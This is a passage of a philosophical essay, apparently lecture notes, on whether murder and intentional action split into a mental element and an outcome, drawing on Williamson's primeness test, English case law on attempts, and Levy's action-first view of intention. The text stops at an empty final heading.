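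The lecture notes on Williamson end with the possibility that every instance of a condition splits into an inner part and an outer part, but that different instances split differently. If this is true of murder, the whisky murder would consist of posting the bottle with a certain intention and the uncle's drinking from it, and the road murder would consist of a different pair of facts. The recombination argument would still be sound, since no single inner condition and outer condition would cover both murders. But a prosecutor only has to prove one murder at a time, and each murder would have separate parts to prove. The prosecutor would still need a way to tell which pairs of facts count as murder, and Holton could say that this relies on a notion we can't break down further.

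An obvious difficulty for Holton is that murder is a crime, and crimes have legal definitions. According to *Trends and drivers of homicide*, a British government publication, murder requires an unlawful killing and an "intent to kill or cause grievous bodily harm". Read literally, this is a conjunction, and Chisholm's nephew would be guilty of murder, but readers assume that the intention must be connected to the killing. Holton could say that they can do this because they already know what murder is. However, people fill obvious gaps in all sorts of rules, and it may be possible to define what they add to this one.

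A related worry is that lawmakers can change what murder is. In *Murderous Intent*, Leigh (2022) proposes that English law stop treating foresight of virtually certain death or serious harm as a form of intention. He would instead count as murder killings that result from heinous kinds of risk-taking by people who know that death or serious harm is likely. If Parliament agreed, some killings might stop being murder and others would become murder. That sounds like changing one element of murder, which favours the factoring view.

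Yet Leigh defends the change by arguing that it would make the crime better match the killings that *should* count as murder. This argument requires an idea of murder that does not just come from the existing definition, since otherwise the definition could not be wrong. Holton could take this as a sign that the legal definition depends on a more basic notion. But the idea could instead be, for example, a judgement about which killings are bad enough to deserve the worst label. Lawmakers can make that judgement while treating what the killer did and what he had in mind as separate facts.

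### Attempted murder

Holton thinks his view also explains some of the problems about criminal attempts. He holds that attempted murder is an offence in its own right, that of attempting to commit the murder. He rejects the idea that it is murder minus the death, as it ought to be if murder were a sum. The attempter would then have the murderer's state of mind and lack only success.

English law seems to support Holton's account, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill and murder does not. A man who stabs someone in the hand, intending only serious injury, is a murderer if the victim dies, but he never attempted murder. Holton's account explains this, because to attempt something is to aim at it, and the man aimed only to injure.

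The stabbing is also a problem for the view that murder and attempted murder differ only by luck. *Criminal Attempts*, a chapter by Duff, points out that legal liability depends on the outcome as well as on what the defendant was trying to do. Someone who tries to kill is guilty of murder if he succeeds but only of attempted murder if he fails. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted to replace both offences with a single one, "Wrongful Homicidal Behaviour". Merging them would be difficult because in some English murders the killer intended only serious harm. Legislators would have to decide whether to exclude some people who are now murderers or include everyone who tries to injure someone seriously without killing them.

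#### What an attempter has to intend

The factoring view can account for the mismatch between murder and attempted murder. Duff's chapter quotes the 1981 English statutory test, under which a person is guilty of an attempt if, "with intent to commit an offence", he does something more than merely preparatory to committing it. Supporters of the split can take this to mean that he must intend to bring about whatever part of the outcome element is missing. In attempted murder the missing part is a death, so he must intend a death. This reading gives the right answer about the stabbing by treating murder as a list of elements.

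The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 1992)*. The defendants threw a petrol bomb at a car with people in it, but it hit a wall instead, and they were charged with attempted aggravated arson. The completed offence requires that a person damage property and be at least reckless about whether the damage endangers someone's life. The court held that a person is guilty of the attempt if he has a state of mind that would be enough for the completed offence and does his best to supply what is missing. Here the missing element was fire damage to the car, so the defendants had to intend that damage, but recklessness about endangering life was enough.

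The mismatch exists only because English murder does not require an intention to kill. If Parliament created a separate offence of first-degree murder that did require one, an attempt to commit it would need the same intention as the completed crime, and the mismatch would disappear for that offence. Because the mismatch depends on a rule that Parliament could repeal, it can hardly prove that murder is a basic notion.

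Holton has a better argument for rejecting subtraction, though it is again a reconstruction. In a variant of Chisholm's story, the uncle jumps clear of the car at the last second. The nephew intends to kill his uncle and has come within inches of doing so. But nearly hitting him was not attempted murder, because the nephew was not driving at him in order to kill him. (Setting off for the house might count as an attempt, but a court would probably call that preparation.) So a guilty mind and a near miss don't add up to an attempted murder, just as a guilty mind and a killing don't add up to a murder. No change to the required intention would solve this problem. The conduct has to carry out the intention, so an attempt needs a link between the two, as murder does.

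#### Recklessness about circumstances

In crimes other than murder, English judges have sometimes done the subtraction that Holton rejects. In *R v Khan* (1990), the defendants had tried and failed to have intercourse with a girl of sixteen, who did not consent. At the time, a man committed rape if he had intercourse with a woman who did not consent and he was reckless about whether she did. The defendants argued that attempted rape required more than recklessness. The Court of Appeal held that it required the same state of mind as rape, and that the two offences differed only in whether intercourse took place.

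*Khan* would be hard to explain if attempts in general had to have their own state of mind. The factoring view explains it by taking the elements of the offence one at a time. The intercourse had not happened, so the men had to intend it. The absence of consent was already a fact, so the ordinary standard for rape applied to it. The same method works for attempted murder, where the result that has not happened is the death.

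The Court of Appeal took a different approach from *Khan* in *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014). Undercover officers had sold metal to scrap dealers who allegedly suspected that it was stolen, though it was not. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed offence of dealing with criminal property, but the court quashed the convictions for attempting that offence because it took "intent to commit an offence" to require an intention covering every element. On this approach, an attempt can require a more demanding mental state than the full offence, even about circumstances, which fits badly with subtraction. The court distinguished *Khan* and did not overrule it, so neither side can claim that English law as a whole supports it.

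Duff proposes a test that treats attempted rape and attempted murder alike. Roughly, a person attempts an offence if he acts on an intention that he could not carry out without committing that offence. The men in *Khan* intended to have intercourse with a girl who was not consenting, and because they were reckless about her consent, they could not have done so without raping her. The man who stabs a hand could do everything he intended without killing anybody, so he does not attempt murder.

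Duff's proposal gives Holton part of what he wants, because it explains an attempt by reference to the completed offence and not just to its mental element. To know whether someone has attempted murder, we have to know what murder is. But we could know this from a list of murder's elements and the links between them, so an attempt can depend on the whole crime even if the crime is not primitive.

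#### Trying to commit a crime and being in the middle of it

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe more openly breaks the completed offence into elements, the conditions that must hold for someone to commit it. On his Guiding Commitment View, which Paul (2014) sets out and then criticises in *Embarking on a Crime*, someone attempts a crime if his intention commits him to every element and that commitment guides what he does. He can be committed to an element either because it is part of what he intends or because it will hold if his intention plays its proper causal role.

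Yaffe's account seems to fit the cases so far. In *Khan*, the men were committed to the girl's lack of consent even if they did not want her to refuse, because it would have been part of the situation if they had carried out their intention. The man who stabs a hand is not committed to a death. The near miss on the road fails the guidance requirement, because the nephew's murderous intention did not guide the car towards his uncle. Yaffe therefore gets the right results by going through the elements one by one, without treating murder as basic. But he relies on the idea of an intention playing its "proper" causal role, and a complete analysis would have to explain what makes a causal role proper.

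Paul objects that Yaffe's theory makes people guilty too early. One of Yaffe's own examples is Jones, who plans to rob a bank but thinks he is too weak to manage it, so he eats an extra bowl of cereal at breakfast to build up his strength. His intention to rob the bank is already guiding him, and he would go on to rob it if nothing stopped him and he did not change his mind. On Yaffe's theory, he has therefore already attempted the robbery by eating the cereal. Yaffe accepts that people can commit an attempt this early but thinks a prosecutor could hardly ever prove it, since people usually eat cereal for other reasons. Paul replies that eating the cereal would not be an attempted robbery even if Jones confessed, so the problem is not one of proof.

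Paul traces the mistake to the idea of trying. Anyone who is trying to do something has already tried to do it, however little progress he has made. But a person can be doing something without having done it. A woman can be baking a cake while she sits on the couch waiting for the oven to heat up, and a man can be crossing the street even if a car hits him before he gets to the other side. Still, people are not always doing what they intend to do. Paul therefore proposes that a person has legally attempted a crime once we can correctly describe him as committing it. Brown is not yet poisoning his great-aunt when he crosses the road to buy rat poison, but he is when he puts it in her omelette.

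Paul refines this with two conditions. First, success must be possible, at least in a weak sense, given the person's abilities, means and circumstances. When Carole Hargis and her lover put a non-venomous tarantula into her husband's blackberry pie, they meant to poison him, but Paul denies that they were poisoning him. Second, an act is mere preparation if the person does it partly because he believes he can't yet commit the crime at will. Jones eats the cereal because he thinks he is still too weak, so he is only preparing.

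*White* fits the proposal fairly well. The dose was too small to kill, but cyanide is an effective poison, and the prosecution suggested White might have been planning to kill his mother slowly with a series of doses. The appeal court held that completing one act in such a series would be an attempt. In Paul's terms, White could have been in the middle of poisoning his mother even though he never finished.

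Other results of Paul's view are harder to accept. It implies that a man who shoots a corpse, thinking it is a living enemy, has not attempted murder, because he could not have succeeded. He is guilty of attempted murder under English law, because Parliament has provided that a person can attempt the impossible. Paul accepts that he may be as blameworthy as a man who shoots a living person, but she thinks he has been lucky and that the law does not have to correct for this kind of luck.

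Paul's account is the closest of these theories to Holton's, because it defines attempting a crime as being in the course of committing it. It still doesn't require murder to be primitive. Paul notes that the description we need may be something like "poisoning" even when the crime is murder, and she accepts that something like Yaffe's conditions about intention must also be met. She does leave something unanalysed in her condition about success, which is that it must be possible for the person to end up having committed the crime *intentionally*. She excludes outcomes that his intention brings about by a freak route, but she does not try to explain, without appealing to intentional action, what makes a route a freak one. O'Brien (2017), in *Actions as Prime*, takes up the wider claim that actions in general are prime, though she warns against copying Williamson's treatment of knowledge too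 closely.

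## The view that intentional action comes before intention

Holton and O'Brien both deny that we can build an intentional action out of a state of mind and an event. That leaves open whether we should explain intentional action through intention or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between causalists, who explain intentional action through intention, and defenders of the action-first view, who explain intending as something that leads to intentional action or falls short of it.

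The philosopher Yair Levy has developed the action-first view in a series of papers. The latest, *The Priority of Intentional Action* (2025), separates the claim that intentional action is *basic*, meaning it has no components that explain it, from the claim that it is *prior* to intention, meaning we understand intention through it. Anything basic is also prior to its supposed components. But intentional action could be prior to intention without being basic, because it might have components of some other kind.

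### Williamson's analogy

The action-first view is modelled on the comparison between knowledge and action at the start of Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits*. In knowledge the mind fits the world, and in action the agent makes the world fit his mind. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", and *Refitting the mirrors* (Miracchi and Carter 2022) illustrates it with a story of Anscombe's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in the purchases, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires and intentions are like the shopper's.

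In 2000 Williamson paired belief with desire. In "Acting on Knowledge" (2017) he replaced desire with intention:

| | Mind fits world | World fits mind |
|---|---|---|
| The successful case | Knowledge | Intentional action |
| What is also there in failure (2000) | Belief | Desire |
| What is also there in failure (2017) | Belief | Intention |

Williamson (2022) explains the change in *Acting on knowledge-how*. He had originally asked what stands to desire as knowledge stands to belief, and so had framed the question using Davidson's psychology, in which beliefs and desires are both inputs to deliberation. The murderous actor wants his colleague dead, believes that a live round would kill him, and works out what to do. His desire is no closer to the shot than his belief is, so desire is a poor counterpart to belief in the table.

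Williamson now argues that intention stands to action as belief stands to knowledge. Whatever plays this role must result from deliberation and be present whether or not the plan succeeds, and intention meets both conditions. Trying fits the role less well, since someone can intend to run a marathon before he dies without ever trying to.

This leaves desire without a place, so Williamson moves it to the left-hand column. He suggests that a desire consists in a belief, such as the belief that something would be good. You can then rationally want each of two friends to get the same job, because it may be true of each that her getting it would be good. A hungry donkey between two equally good bales of hay can likewise want to start with the left one and want to start with the right one, but if it intended both, the intentions would interfere with each other.

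When everything goes well, a person knows that some result would be good, knows a way to bring it about, and intentionally brings it about in that way. Williamson builds up to this case from one in which the person has only beliefs and an intention. But he thinks we should understand the beliefs and the intention through the successful case, as what remains of it once we allow for things going wrong. An action can go well in this sense even if it is immoral. The actor's action goes well if he murders his colleague, and if he misses, only his intention is left.

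On Williamson's account, a murderer and a man who shoots and misses can share an intention, as they can on the factoring view. The disagreement is about whether intention or intentional action comes first, and an analogy can hardly settle that. The analogy will appeal to someone who already accepts the knowledge-first view, but it gives a causalist little reason to change his mind.

Miracchi and Carter also think the analogy has the wrong structure. They accept that action is related to intention as knowledge is to belief, because each pair consists of an achievement and an attempt at it. But other attitudes, such as understanding a subject, also have this structure, and the table cannot include them. They also deny that action consists only in making the world fit one's mind, since the standards for acting well also require the mind to fit the world. If they are right, the idea that action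 mirrors knowledge must be dropped, but the claim relevant to murder, that intentional action comes before intention, could still be true.

O'Brien has a different worry about comparing action with knowledge. Someone who believes that it is raining is right if it is raining, and the rain is separate from her knowledge of it. But if someone is walking, her success would consist in her walking, which is the action itself. O'Brien calls this an internal relation between an action and its success condition, and says that most cases of knowledge have nothing like it. This makes action look even harder to split than knowledge, because we can't begin by separating the successful outcome from the action.

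However, O'Brien allows that actions on other things may be different. If Polly puts the kettle on the stove, the kettle's being on the stove is plausibly a result distinct from her putting it there. Killing seems to be like this, since we can describe the colleague's death without mentioning anything anybody did. So this reason for resisting the split applies better to the actor's moving his finger than to his killing someone.

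### Intending as succeeding or failing

Levy's *Intentional action first* (2013) begins by comparing two failed attempts at definition. Philosophers tried to define knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, but critics kept finding lucky true beliefs that met the condition. Causalists similarly said that an intentional action is one caused by an intention, and critics found cases of deviant causation, such as the nephew whose murderous thoughts made him drive too fast. Some philosophers, including Joshua Shepherd and Carlotta Pavese, are still looking for a better account of how intentions cause intentional actions. Levy takes the comparison as a reason to try out the hypothesis that intentional action is basic and see what it can explain.

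Intention is an important test case because causalists treat it as an ingredient of intentional action. In the leading account, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that an intention is a state much like a plan. It is fairly stable, saves us from deliberating again, and ought to be consistent with our other plans. The same kind of state guides what we do when the time comes to act.

In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Levy objects that this account fits plans for next week better than sudden actions. Someone who catches a ball as it flies past does so intentionally, but he had no plan, and he may not try anything else if his first grab misses. Bratman suggests that the catcher may be carrying out a standing policy of protecting himself from flying objects. Levy replies that there must be a first time anyone catches one, before he has such a policy.

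Suppose a man is gathering wood with the intention of making a fire. On Levy's account, either he is intentionally making a fire, and gathering the wood is part of that, or his fire-making is botched, perhaps because the wood is too damp. Levy denies that a single mental state of intending is present in both cases. He borrows this structure from a view of perception on which seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, however alike they seem. We understand the botched case through the successful one, as we understand a broken clock by knowing what a working clock does.

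Levy makes a much more radical claim than Williamson. Suppose two actors each try to shoot a colleague, and one pistol fires while the other jams. If Levy is right, one man is killing intentionally and the other is botching an intentional killing, and they need not share any state of intending while they act. A prosecutor would say instead that they had the same intention but different luck.

The obvious objection is that failure can seem exactly like success to the person who fails. Suppose a blindfolded man tries to raise his arm, not knowing that it is paralysed and numb. When the blindfold comes off, he is surprised that the arm hasn't moved. He seems to have intended to raise it, and his state of mind seems to have been the same as if he had succeeded.

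Levy replies that a state counts as an intention because of what it does rather than how it feels. Someone who fails usually tries again, tries another way or gives up. The paralysed man does none of these only because, in the story, he gets no information about his arm. Levy thinks such an unusual case is poor evidence about what happens whenever people act.

A causalist can answer that the two men have the same dispositions but are in different circumstances. Either man would pull the trigger again if his pistol jammed and stop if it fired. This seems right, and it explains why they behaved differently without assuming a difference in their minds.

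Levy's response is that facts about action sometimes explain more than facts about intention. Suppose a chief executive is interviewing job candidates. We could explain this by saying that she *intends* to expand the business or that she *is expanding* it. If the expansion had stalled, she might still have intended it but put off hiring anyone. So the interviews are less likely given only her intention than given that she is expanding the business. Adding that the business is growing is not enough either, because news of her intention might have provoked a hostile takeover that made it grow.

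The argument resembles Williamson's argument about the caller who keeps knocking because he knows you are in. It is a good reason to keep mentioning actions when we explain what people do. But it doesn't show that the executive has no intention when the expansion succeeds, and the causalist only needs the intention to be present.

Williamson is unhappy with either-or accounts like this. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he considers the parallel view that believing something is either knowing it or merely believing it. He says the equivalence is trivial, because everyone who knows something also believes it, and that "merely believing" is an artificial category containing all belief that isn't knowledge. He still denies that knowledge is belief plus other things. His complaint seems to apply to Levy's botched actions, which Levy admits are a motley collection. A supporter of the action-first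 view might therefore do better to follow Williamson and accept that successful and failed actions share an intention.

### What infants recognise first

Levy's 2025 argument is about concepts. He models it on an argument by the philosopher Jennifer Nagel that children understand knowledge before belief. In one study she used, 39 per cent of three-year-olds could reliably answer questions about whether someone knew a fact, but only 6 per cent could reliably answer questions about a false belief. Critics replied that 15-month-old infants, tested in other ways, already seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, and that a concept learned early may change later.

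Levy tries to avoid both problems. He argues that infants recognise intentional action before intention, that these concepts do not change radically as children grow up, and that the concepts are neither independent of each other nor learned together. If all this is right, we understand intention through intentional action.

Much of his evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at a scene, since they look longer at what they did not expect. Experimenters usually repeat an opening scene until the infants lose interest, so that novelty alone does not explain the result.

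In a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, five-month-olds watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place and grasped the other toy than when it went to the other place and grasped the same toy. They apparently took the reach to be for the first toy. In a follow-up with six-month-olds, the hand dropped backwards on to the toy, as if by accident, and the infants showed no such preference.

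Gergely Csibra and colleagues (2003) showed one-year-olds a ball that rolled behind a screen and seemed to jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there had been nothing to jump over. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues (2005) showed infants a beanbag flying over a barrier on to a stage. The infants looked longer if a hand then appeared on the side where the beanbag had landed, as though they had expected the thrower to be on the other side. They showed no such expectation about where a toy train would appear. So infants seem to recognise agents as well as goals.

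Levy uses failed actions to find out when infants recognise an intention, because an infant who sees a successful action could infer its goal from the result. Andrew Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch adults try and fail to do things such as pull an object apart. These children then did what the adults had been trying to do as reliably as children who had seen the adults succeed. In a later study by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello, 12-month-olds copied only the successful actions.

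Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman (2009) found signs of understanding somewhat earlier. Infants watched a hand reach over a barrier for a ball and fall short, and the experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants of 10 and 12 months looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout path than if it went straight to the ball. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had first seen the reach succeed. Levy concludes that infants recognise intentional action by about three to six months and intention at about ten.

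One objection is that a sunflower turns towards the sun and a missile homes in on its target, but neither acts intentionally. Levy replies that infants need to add an agent to a goal, not an intention. He thinks "goal-directed behaviour by an agent" comes close enough to intentional action, though it would wrongly include a sleepwalker making a cup of tea.

Infants may instead have learned only rules about how things move, such as that hands keep reaching for the same object. Levy objects that this explanation needs a huge number of rules, that its supporters invent these rules after seeing each result, and that young infants have had little chance to learn some of them.

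Other psychologists think young infants understand every basic kind of mental state. Levy replies that they still have to explain why eight-month-olds do badly with failed actions. He prefers theories on which infants track people's goals without representing their mental states, much as someone might avoid toxic food by its smell without knowing what toxicity is. But he says his argument does not depend on these theories, because infants might understand belief and desire early and intention later.

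As evidence that adult thought is continuous with infant thought, he cites a study in which adults described animated shapes. They used the language of intention in 75 per cent of the scenarios where infants had attributed goals to the shapes, and in 13 per cent of those where infants had not. Other researchers followed children over several years and found that those who had taken in a goal-directed scene quickly as infants did better at age four on tests of understanding other people's minds.

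This is respectable evidence about the order in which children learn to interpret people, but it is less clear what it shows about intention. Levy uses "intention" to mean Bratman's plan-like state. An infant who can tell what a failing hand is reaching for has recognised the goal of something happening in front of her, which is not the same as recognising a plan. Children may well come to understand plans much later than ten months, which would fit Levy's ordering, but the studies of failed reaching don't show this.

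Levy draws on a theory by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, but they hold that nobody can represent an intentional action as such without representing intentions or beliefs and desires. On their view, infants start with a simpler notion of goal-directed behaviour, which need not be the adult notion of acting intentionally. The difference matters because a court that had only the simpler notion might be unable to tell a sleepwalker from a murderer.

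Even if Levy is right that the concept of intentional action comes before the concept of intention, an intention could still be part of what an intentional action is. Children recognise water long before they learn that it contains hydrogen. Levy acknowledges that a causalist could fall back on a claim about what actions are, though he doubts that many would want to. In a dispute about murder this position looks quite attractive, because a causalist could accept every result about infants and still say that an intention is part of what makes a killing a murder.

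### Actions in progress

An older argument for starting with action is based on how we explain what people do, and does not rely on the comparison with knowledge. Anscombe saw little difference between saying that a woman is making tea and saying that she is putting the kettle on in order to make tea. Both explain what she is doing with the kettle by placing it within a larger action. Michael Thompson, who builds on Anscombe, thinks that the fundamental way to explain an action is by the larger action it belongs to, as when we say that someone is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. We can also say that she is breaking them because she wants to make an omelette, but he regards that explanation as derivative.

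Douglas Lavin develops the thought in "Action as a Form of Temporal Unity", which O'Brien cites as another argument against reducing action to something else. Actions take time, and as Paul's examples showed, a person can be in the middle of one she never finishes. Causalists, however, tend to look back on an action as a finished event and ask what caused it. When a woman crosses a road, she looks, steps off the kerb and walks, and these belong to one action because she does each in order to get across. If we ignore that she does them as means to this end, it is hard to say what single event her intention is supposed to have caused.

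*Thabo Meli* fits this account well. The judges treated the blows in the hut and the fall from the cliff as one transaction because the men had planned them together. On Lavin's view, this was more than a convenient way to uphold the convictions, because an action's purpose helps determine what is part of it.

A causalist can reply that an intention may last as long as the action and guide each stage, rather than only starting it. The men's plan could then unite the blows and what they did at the cliff into one action. If so, Lavin's point refutes only the crudest version of causalism. Causalists who give this reply still have to explain what guidance is, and whether they can do so without relying on the idea of someone acting intentionally.

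Duff reaches a similar position starting from the criminal law. He argues that we usually find an intention *in* what someone does and the circumstances in which he does it. He rejects the idea that we observe only "colourless movements" and have to infer the states of mind behind them. We normally see a man aiming a pistol or reaching for a glass. Seeing only an arm changing its position takes some effort, and most of what people do would be hard to describe in those terms.

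The stage shootings do not refute Duff, even though the murder and the two accidents looked identical on film. To find out which was the murder, a detective would look at what else the actor did, such as how he loaded the pistol and what he wrote to his friends. Duff can describe these as further actions that show what the shooting was part of, while defenders of the factoring view can treat them as evidence of a separate mental state. Both descriptions fit the detective's work equally well, so the way we find out about intentions does not show which view is right.

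Duff also points out that the outcome element of a crime sometimes includes a state of mind. For example, if someone slips a packet of drugs into a woman's bag and she doesn't know it is there, she does not possess the drugs in the sense that English criminal law requires. We therefore can't fully describe the outcome element of possession without saying something about what the person knew. This is an objection to dividing every crime into a mental element and an outcome. It is a weaker objection to dividing murder, because a person can kill somebody without knowing or intending anything about it.

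### Intentions that nobody acts on

If we explain intention through action, we must also account for people who intend to act but never do. For example, the actor who intends at breakfast to kill his colleague may change his mind by lunch, without having killed or tried to kill anyone.

Thompson says little about such cases, but Will Small has proposed an account in the same spirit. An action in progress has an order of means and ends. Small thinks an intention for the future has a matching order in the agent's thought, because the agent knows how he could do what he intends. In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Levy objects that he can intend to spend a sabbatical abroad in three years without knowing what he would need to arrange. He knows that it is possible because his colleagues have done it, but his intention need not yet include any steps for doing it.

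Levy instead says that an intention for the future is a state in virtue of which, if it lasts until the time comes, the person will either do the thing intentionally or botch it. This covers the actor who changes his mind, since his state did not last. It works less well for an actor who still intends to kill but sleeps through the performance, because he doesn't kill anyone and it would be a stretch to say that he botched an intentional killing. Levy could add the condition that nothing prevents the person from starting, but he would then have to say what counts as prevention.

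Levy also allows that intentions for the future may be just the plan-like states that Bratman describes. He thinks such a state ends when the action begins, because the plan is no longer needed. But someone who poisons his great-aunt over several weeks is already killing her on any given morning and still has plans for the next dose, so it is hard to believe that his plan ended when he began. If the plan continues while he acts, it is the kind of mental state the causalist needs.

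A supporter of the action-first view could reply that we still identify this state by the action it is for. But we also identify poisons by what they do to people, and a chemist can still find cyanide in a bottle and describe it without mentioning any deaths. Bratman hopes to describe intentions in a similar way, by their role in deliberation and planning. If he succeeds, intention could be a separate part of action even though we first understood it through action.

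### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Bratman also has an example in which a man seems to do something intentionally without intending to do it. The man plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each, he has to guide a missile to a target. He knows that the games are linked so that he can hit only one of the targets, but both are difficult to hit, and he has a better chance of hitting one if he tries for both. He hits the target on the left through skill.

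The player surely hit the left-hand target intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he presumably also intended to hit the right-hand one, since he was trying equally hard for both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Bratman thinks that would be irrational, and the player is not irrational. Bratman therefore concludes that the player was guided by a desire, and hit the left-hand target intentionally without intending to hit it.

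A causalist can accept Bratman's conclusion that the player hits a target intentionally without intending to hit it, by saying that a desire causes the action instead of an intention. The conclusion is a bigger problem for Levy's account of intention, which implies that anyone who does something intentionally acts with an intention to do it. Levy thinks it is perfectly rational for the player to intend to hit each target, even though the player knows he can't hit both. He sees Bratman's conclusion as a reason to doubt the planning account, because it weakens the connection between intending and acting intentionally.

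Levy's answer seems better for this case. Williamson's donkey can't go for both bales first, but the player can use both hands at once. A court would also readily find that a gunman who aims two pistols at two people, knowing that only one pistol will fire, intended to kill each of them.

Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment on side effects is harder to deal with. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one version, the chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to maximise profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version the programme *helps* the environment, and only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

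The chairman has the same aim and the same indifference in both stories. Knobe and Arudra Burra later suggested that people's use of "intentionally" stays close to their use of "intention" when behaviour is good, but is closer to their idea of foresight when behaviour is bad. Duff similarly thinks that Barrett killed the people near the prison intentionally without intending their deaths.

Levy replies briefly that he is concerned with the concepts as philosophers study them, which is awkward because his argument relied on how infants and untrained adults interpret what they see. His second brief reply, that the concepts could be connected less simply than philosophers suppose, is more persuasive. The 82 per cent may also have been expressing blame more than describing what the chairman did.

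If they were right, though, both orders of explanation have a problem. Causalists can't say that every intentional action carries out an intention. They could still split the chairman's deed into a mental element and an outcome by using foresight in place of intention, as the Model Penal Code does when it counts knowledge as enough for murder. Levy's formula would imply that the chairman intended to harm the environment, which he did not. To avoid this, Levy would have to exclude side effects, and it is hard to say which effects are side effects without first knowing what the chairman intended.

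## Whether a better link between intention and death repairs the sum

The nephew who runs his uncle over while looking at the radio intends to kill him and does kill him, but does not murder him. Holton and the causalists can agree about that. Causalists think the case lacks a link between the intention and the death, and that murder can be analysed once someone describes that link. Holton thinks nobody can describe it without already relying on the idea of murder. Several philosophers, however, doubt that mixing cases in this way shows much.

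### Driving lawfully

Leite uses lawful driving as a counterexample to the recombination test. A woman who drives on the right where the law requires the right is driving lawfully, and so is a man who drives on the left where the law requires the left. Combining her driving with his law gives someone who drives unlawfully, on the right where the law requires the left. Driving lawfully is therefore prime by Williamson's test, yet it plainly consists of how someone drives and what the law requires. Leite grants that the test works as Williamson describes it, but denies that it shows whether any particular case of knowing is made of parts.

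Ruben is more critical and thinks the test rests on an ambiguity. Hearing from Brown that someone rigged the election is a more specific condition than hearing it from somebody, just as being a red apple is more specific than being an apple. If we are analysing knowledge from testimony in general, the parts can't mention Smith or Brown, so Ruben thinks we have nothing to swap. If the parts do mention them, they belong to two different conditions, knowing from Smith and knowing from Brown, and we shouldn't expect part of one to combine with part of the other to give either condition. Similarly, combining "unmarried" from the definition of "bachelor" with "fox" from the definition of "vixen" describes neither a bachelor nor a vixen, but nobody infers that we can't define those words.

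Williamson swaps situations rather than parts of definitions, which this objection seems to miss. The two conditions can be general: the woman trusts somebody who told her about the election, and somebody who told her about it is trustworthy. Neither mentions Smith or Brown. Both hold when she trusts only Smith and only Brown is trustworthy, but she still doesn't know. Ruben considers a wording that avoids this result: the second condition requires "that person", meaning whoever she trusts, to be trustworthy. But this condition is no longer about her surroundings alone, because it also depends on whom she trusts.

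Ruben also calls the three cases redundant, because one counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But one counterexample refutes only that definition, while the three cases together rule out every way of splitting knowledge into an inner and an outer requirement. *Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* shows that the woman in the mixed case meets any inner or outer requirement that knowing could have, yet she does not know.

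Another worry is that the cases that go into the mixture may not be genuine. In one of Williamson's examples, a person with a brain lesion registers only what is on her right. There is water on her right and gin that looks just like it on her left. *Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* objects that she could so easily have been looking at the gin that she may not know she is seeing water. Whether or not this objection succeeds, murder doesn't have the same problem, because posting a man poisoned whisky or steering a car into him can clearly be murder.

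The test is therefore still a valid proof, but Leite is right about how little it proves. Driving lawfully requires the driving to match the law, and no condition on the driving alone, combined with a condition on the law alone, is equivalent to that match. Many conditions that depend on a relation between two things will be prime for this reason, but they can still have good definitions. Ruben defines driving lawfully, for example, as driving on whichever side the law of the place requires.

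### Adding the link

Anthony Brueckner complained that Williamson's story about the election leaves out a cause. As Ruben explains the complaint, the woman knows only if what a trustworthy person told her caused her belief. Hannes Leitgeb similarly said that the same informant has to be both trusted and trustworthy.

Adding such a link concedes Williamson's point, though, since the link is neither inside the agent nor in her surroundings. Ruben, a critic of the test, also finds it hard to see how the parts could still recombine freely once a causal condition is added.

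Williamson also replies that no such repair has worked. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, quotes his remark that philosophers have tried to save their analyses of action by adding "epicycles", the extra circles astronomers once used to patch up their models of the planets. Shepherd quotes it because he thinks his own repair does work. Not everyone has given up on the sum itself. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009), a reply to *Knowledge and Its Limits*, argues that knowing is composite and still has a distinctive role in causing behaviour. If so, the example of the caller who keeps knocking because he knows you are in is no evidence that knowledge lacks parts.

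Ruben mentions a definition that builds in Leitgeb's point. The woman knows from testimony if and only if there is someone whom she trusts and who is trustworthy. Writing *T* for "she trusts" and *W* for "is trustworthy", we can compare this with the definition that the mixed case refutes:

- Refuted: ∃*x* *T*(*x*) and ∃*x* *W*(*x*). She trusts someone, and someone is trustworthy.
- Still standing: ∃*x* (*T*(*x*) and *W*(*x*)). There is someone who is both.

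Both halves of the surviving definition must be true of the same person, so although it contains an "and", it is not a conjunction of two separate conditions. Ruben does not object to the definition and only points out that it does not help someone who wants parts that can exist separately.

We can repair the definition of murder in the same way. Leaving aside justification and the partial defences, we might say that a person commits murder if an act that carries out his intention to kill causes a death. That act is posting the bottle in the whisky case and steering at the uncle in the road case. The mixed case is not murder, because posting the bottle killed nobody and the driving that killed the uncle did not carry out the intention.

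We have to read "carrying out" in the formula strictly, so that the act is the one by which the person means to kill. Chisholm's nephew was driving to his uncle's house to kill him there, so in a loose sense his driving was part of carrying out his plan. The strict reading still covers the four men in *Thabo Meli*. They did not mean to kill anyone when they rolled what they took for a corpse over the cliff, but they did mean to kill with the blows in the hut, and those blows led to the death through the men's mistake.

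This account is more than a conjunction of a mental element and an outcome, so Holton is right to that extent. But it also has at least the form of an analysis, because it lists what must be true and how the items must be related, without using the word "murder". Whether it avoids the idea of killing intentionally depends on what "carrying out" means.

### The climber who loses his grip

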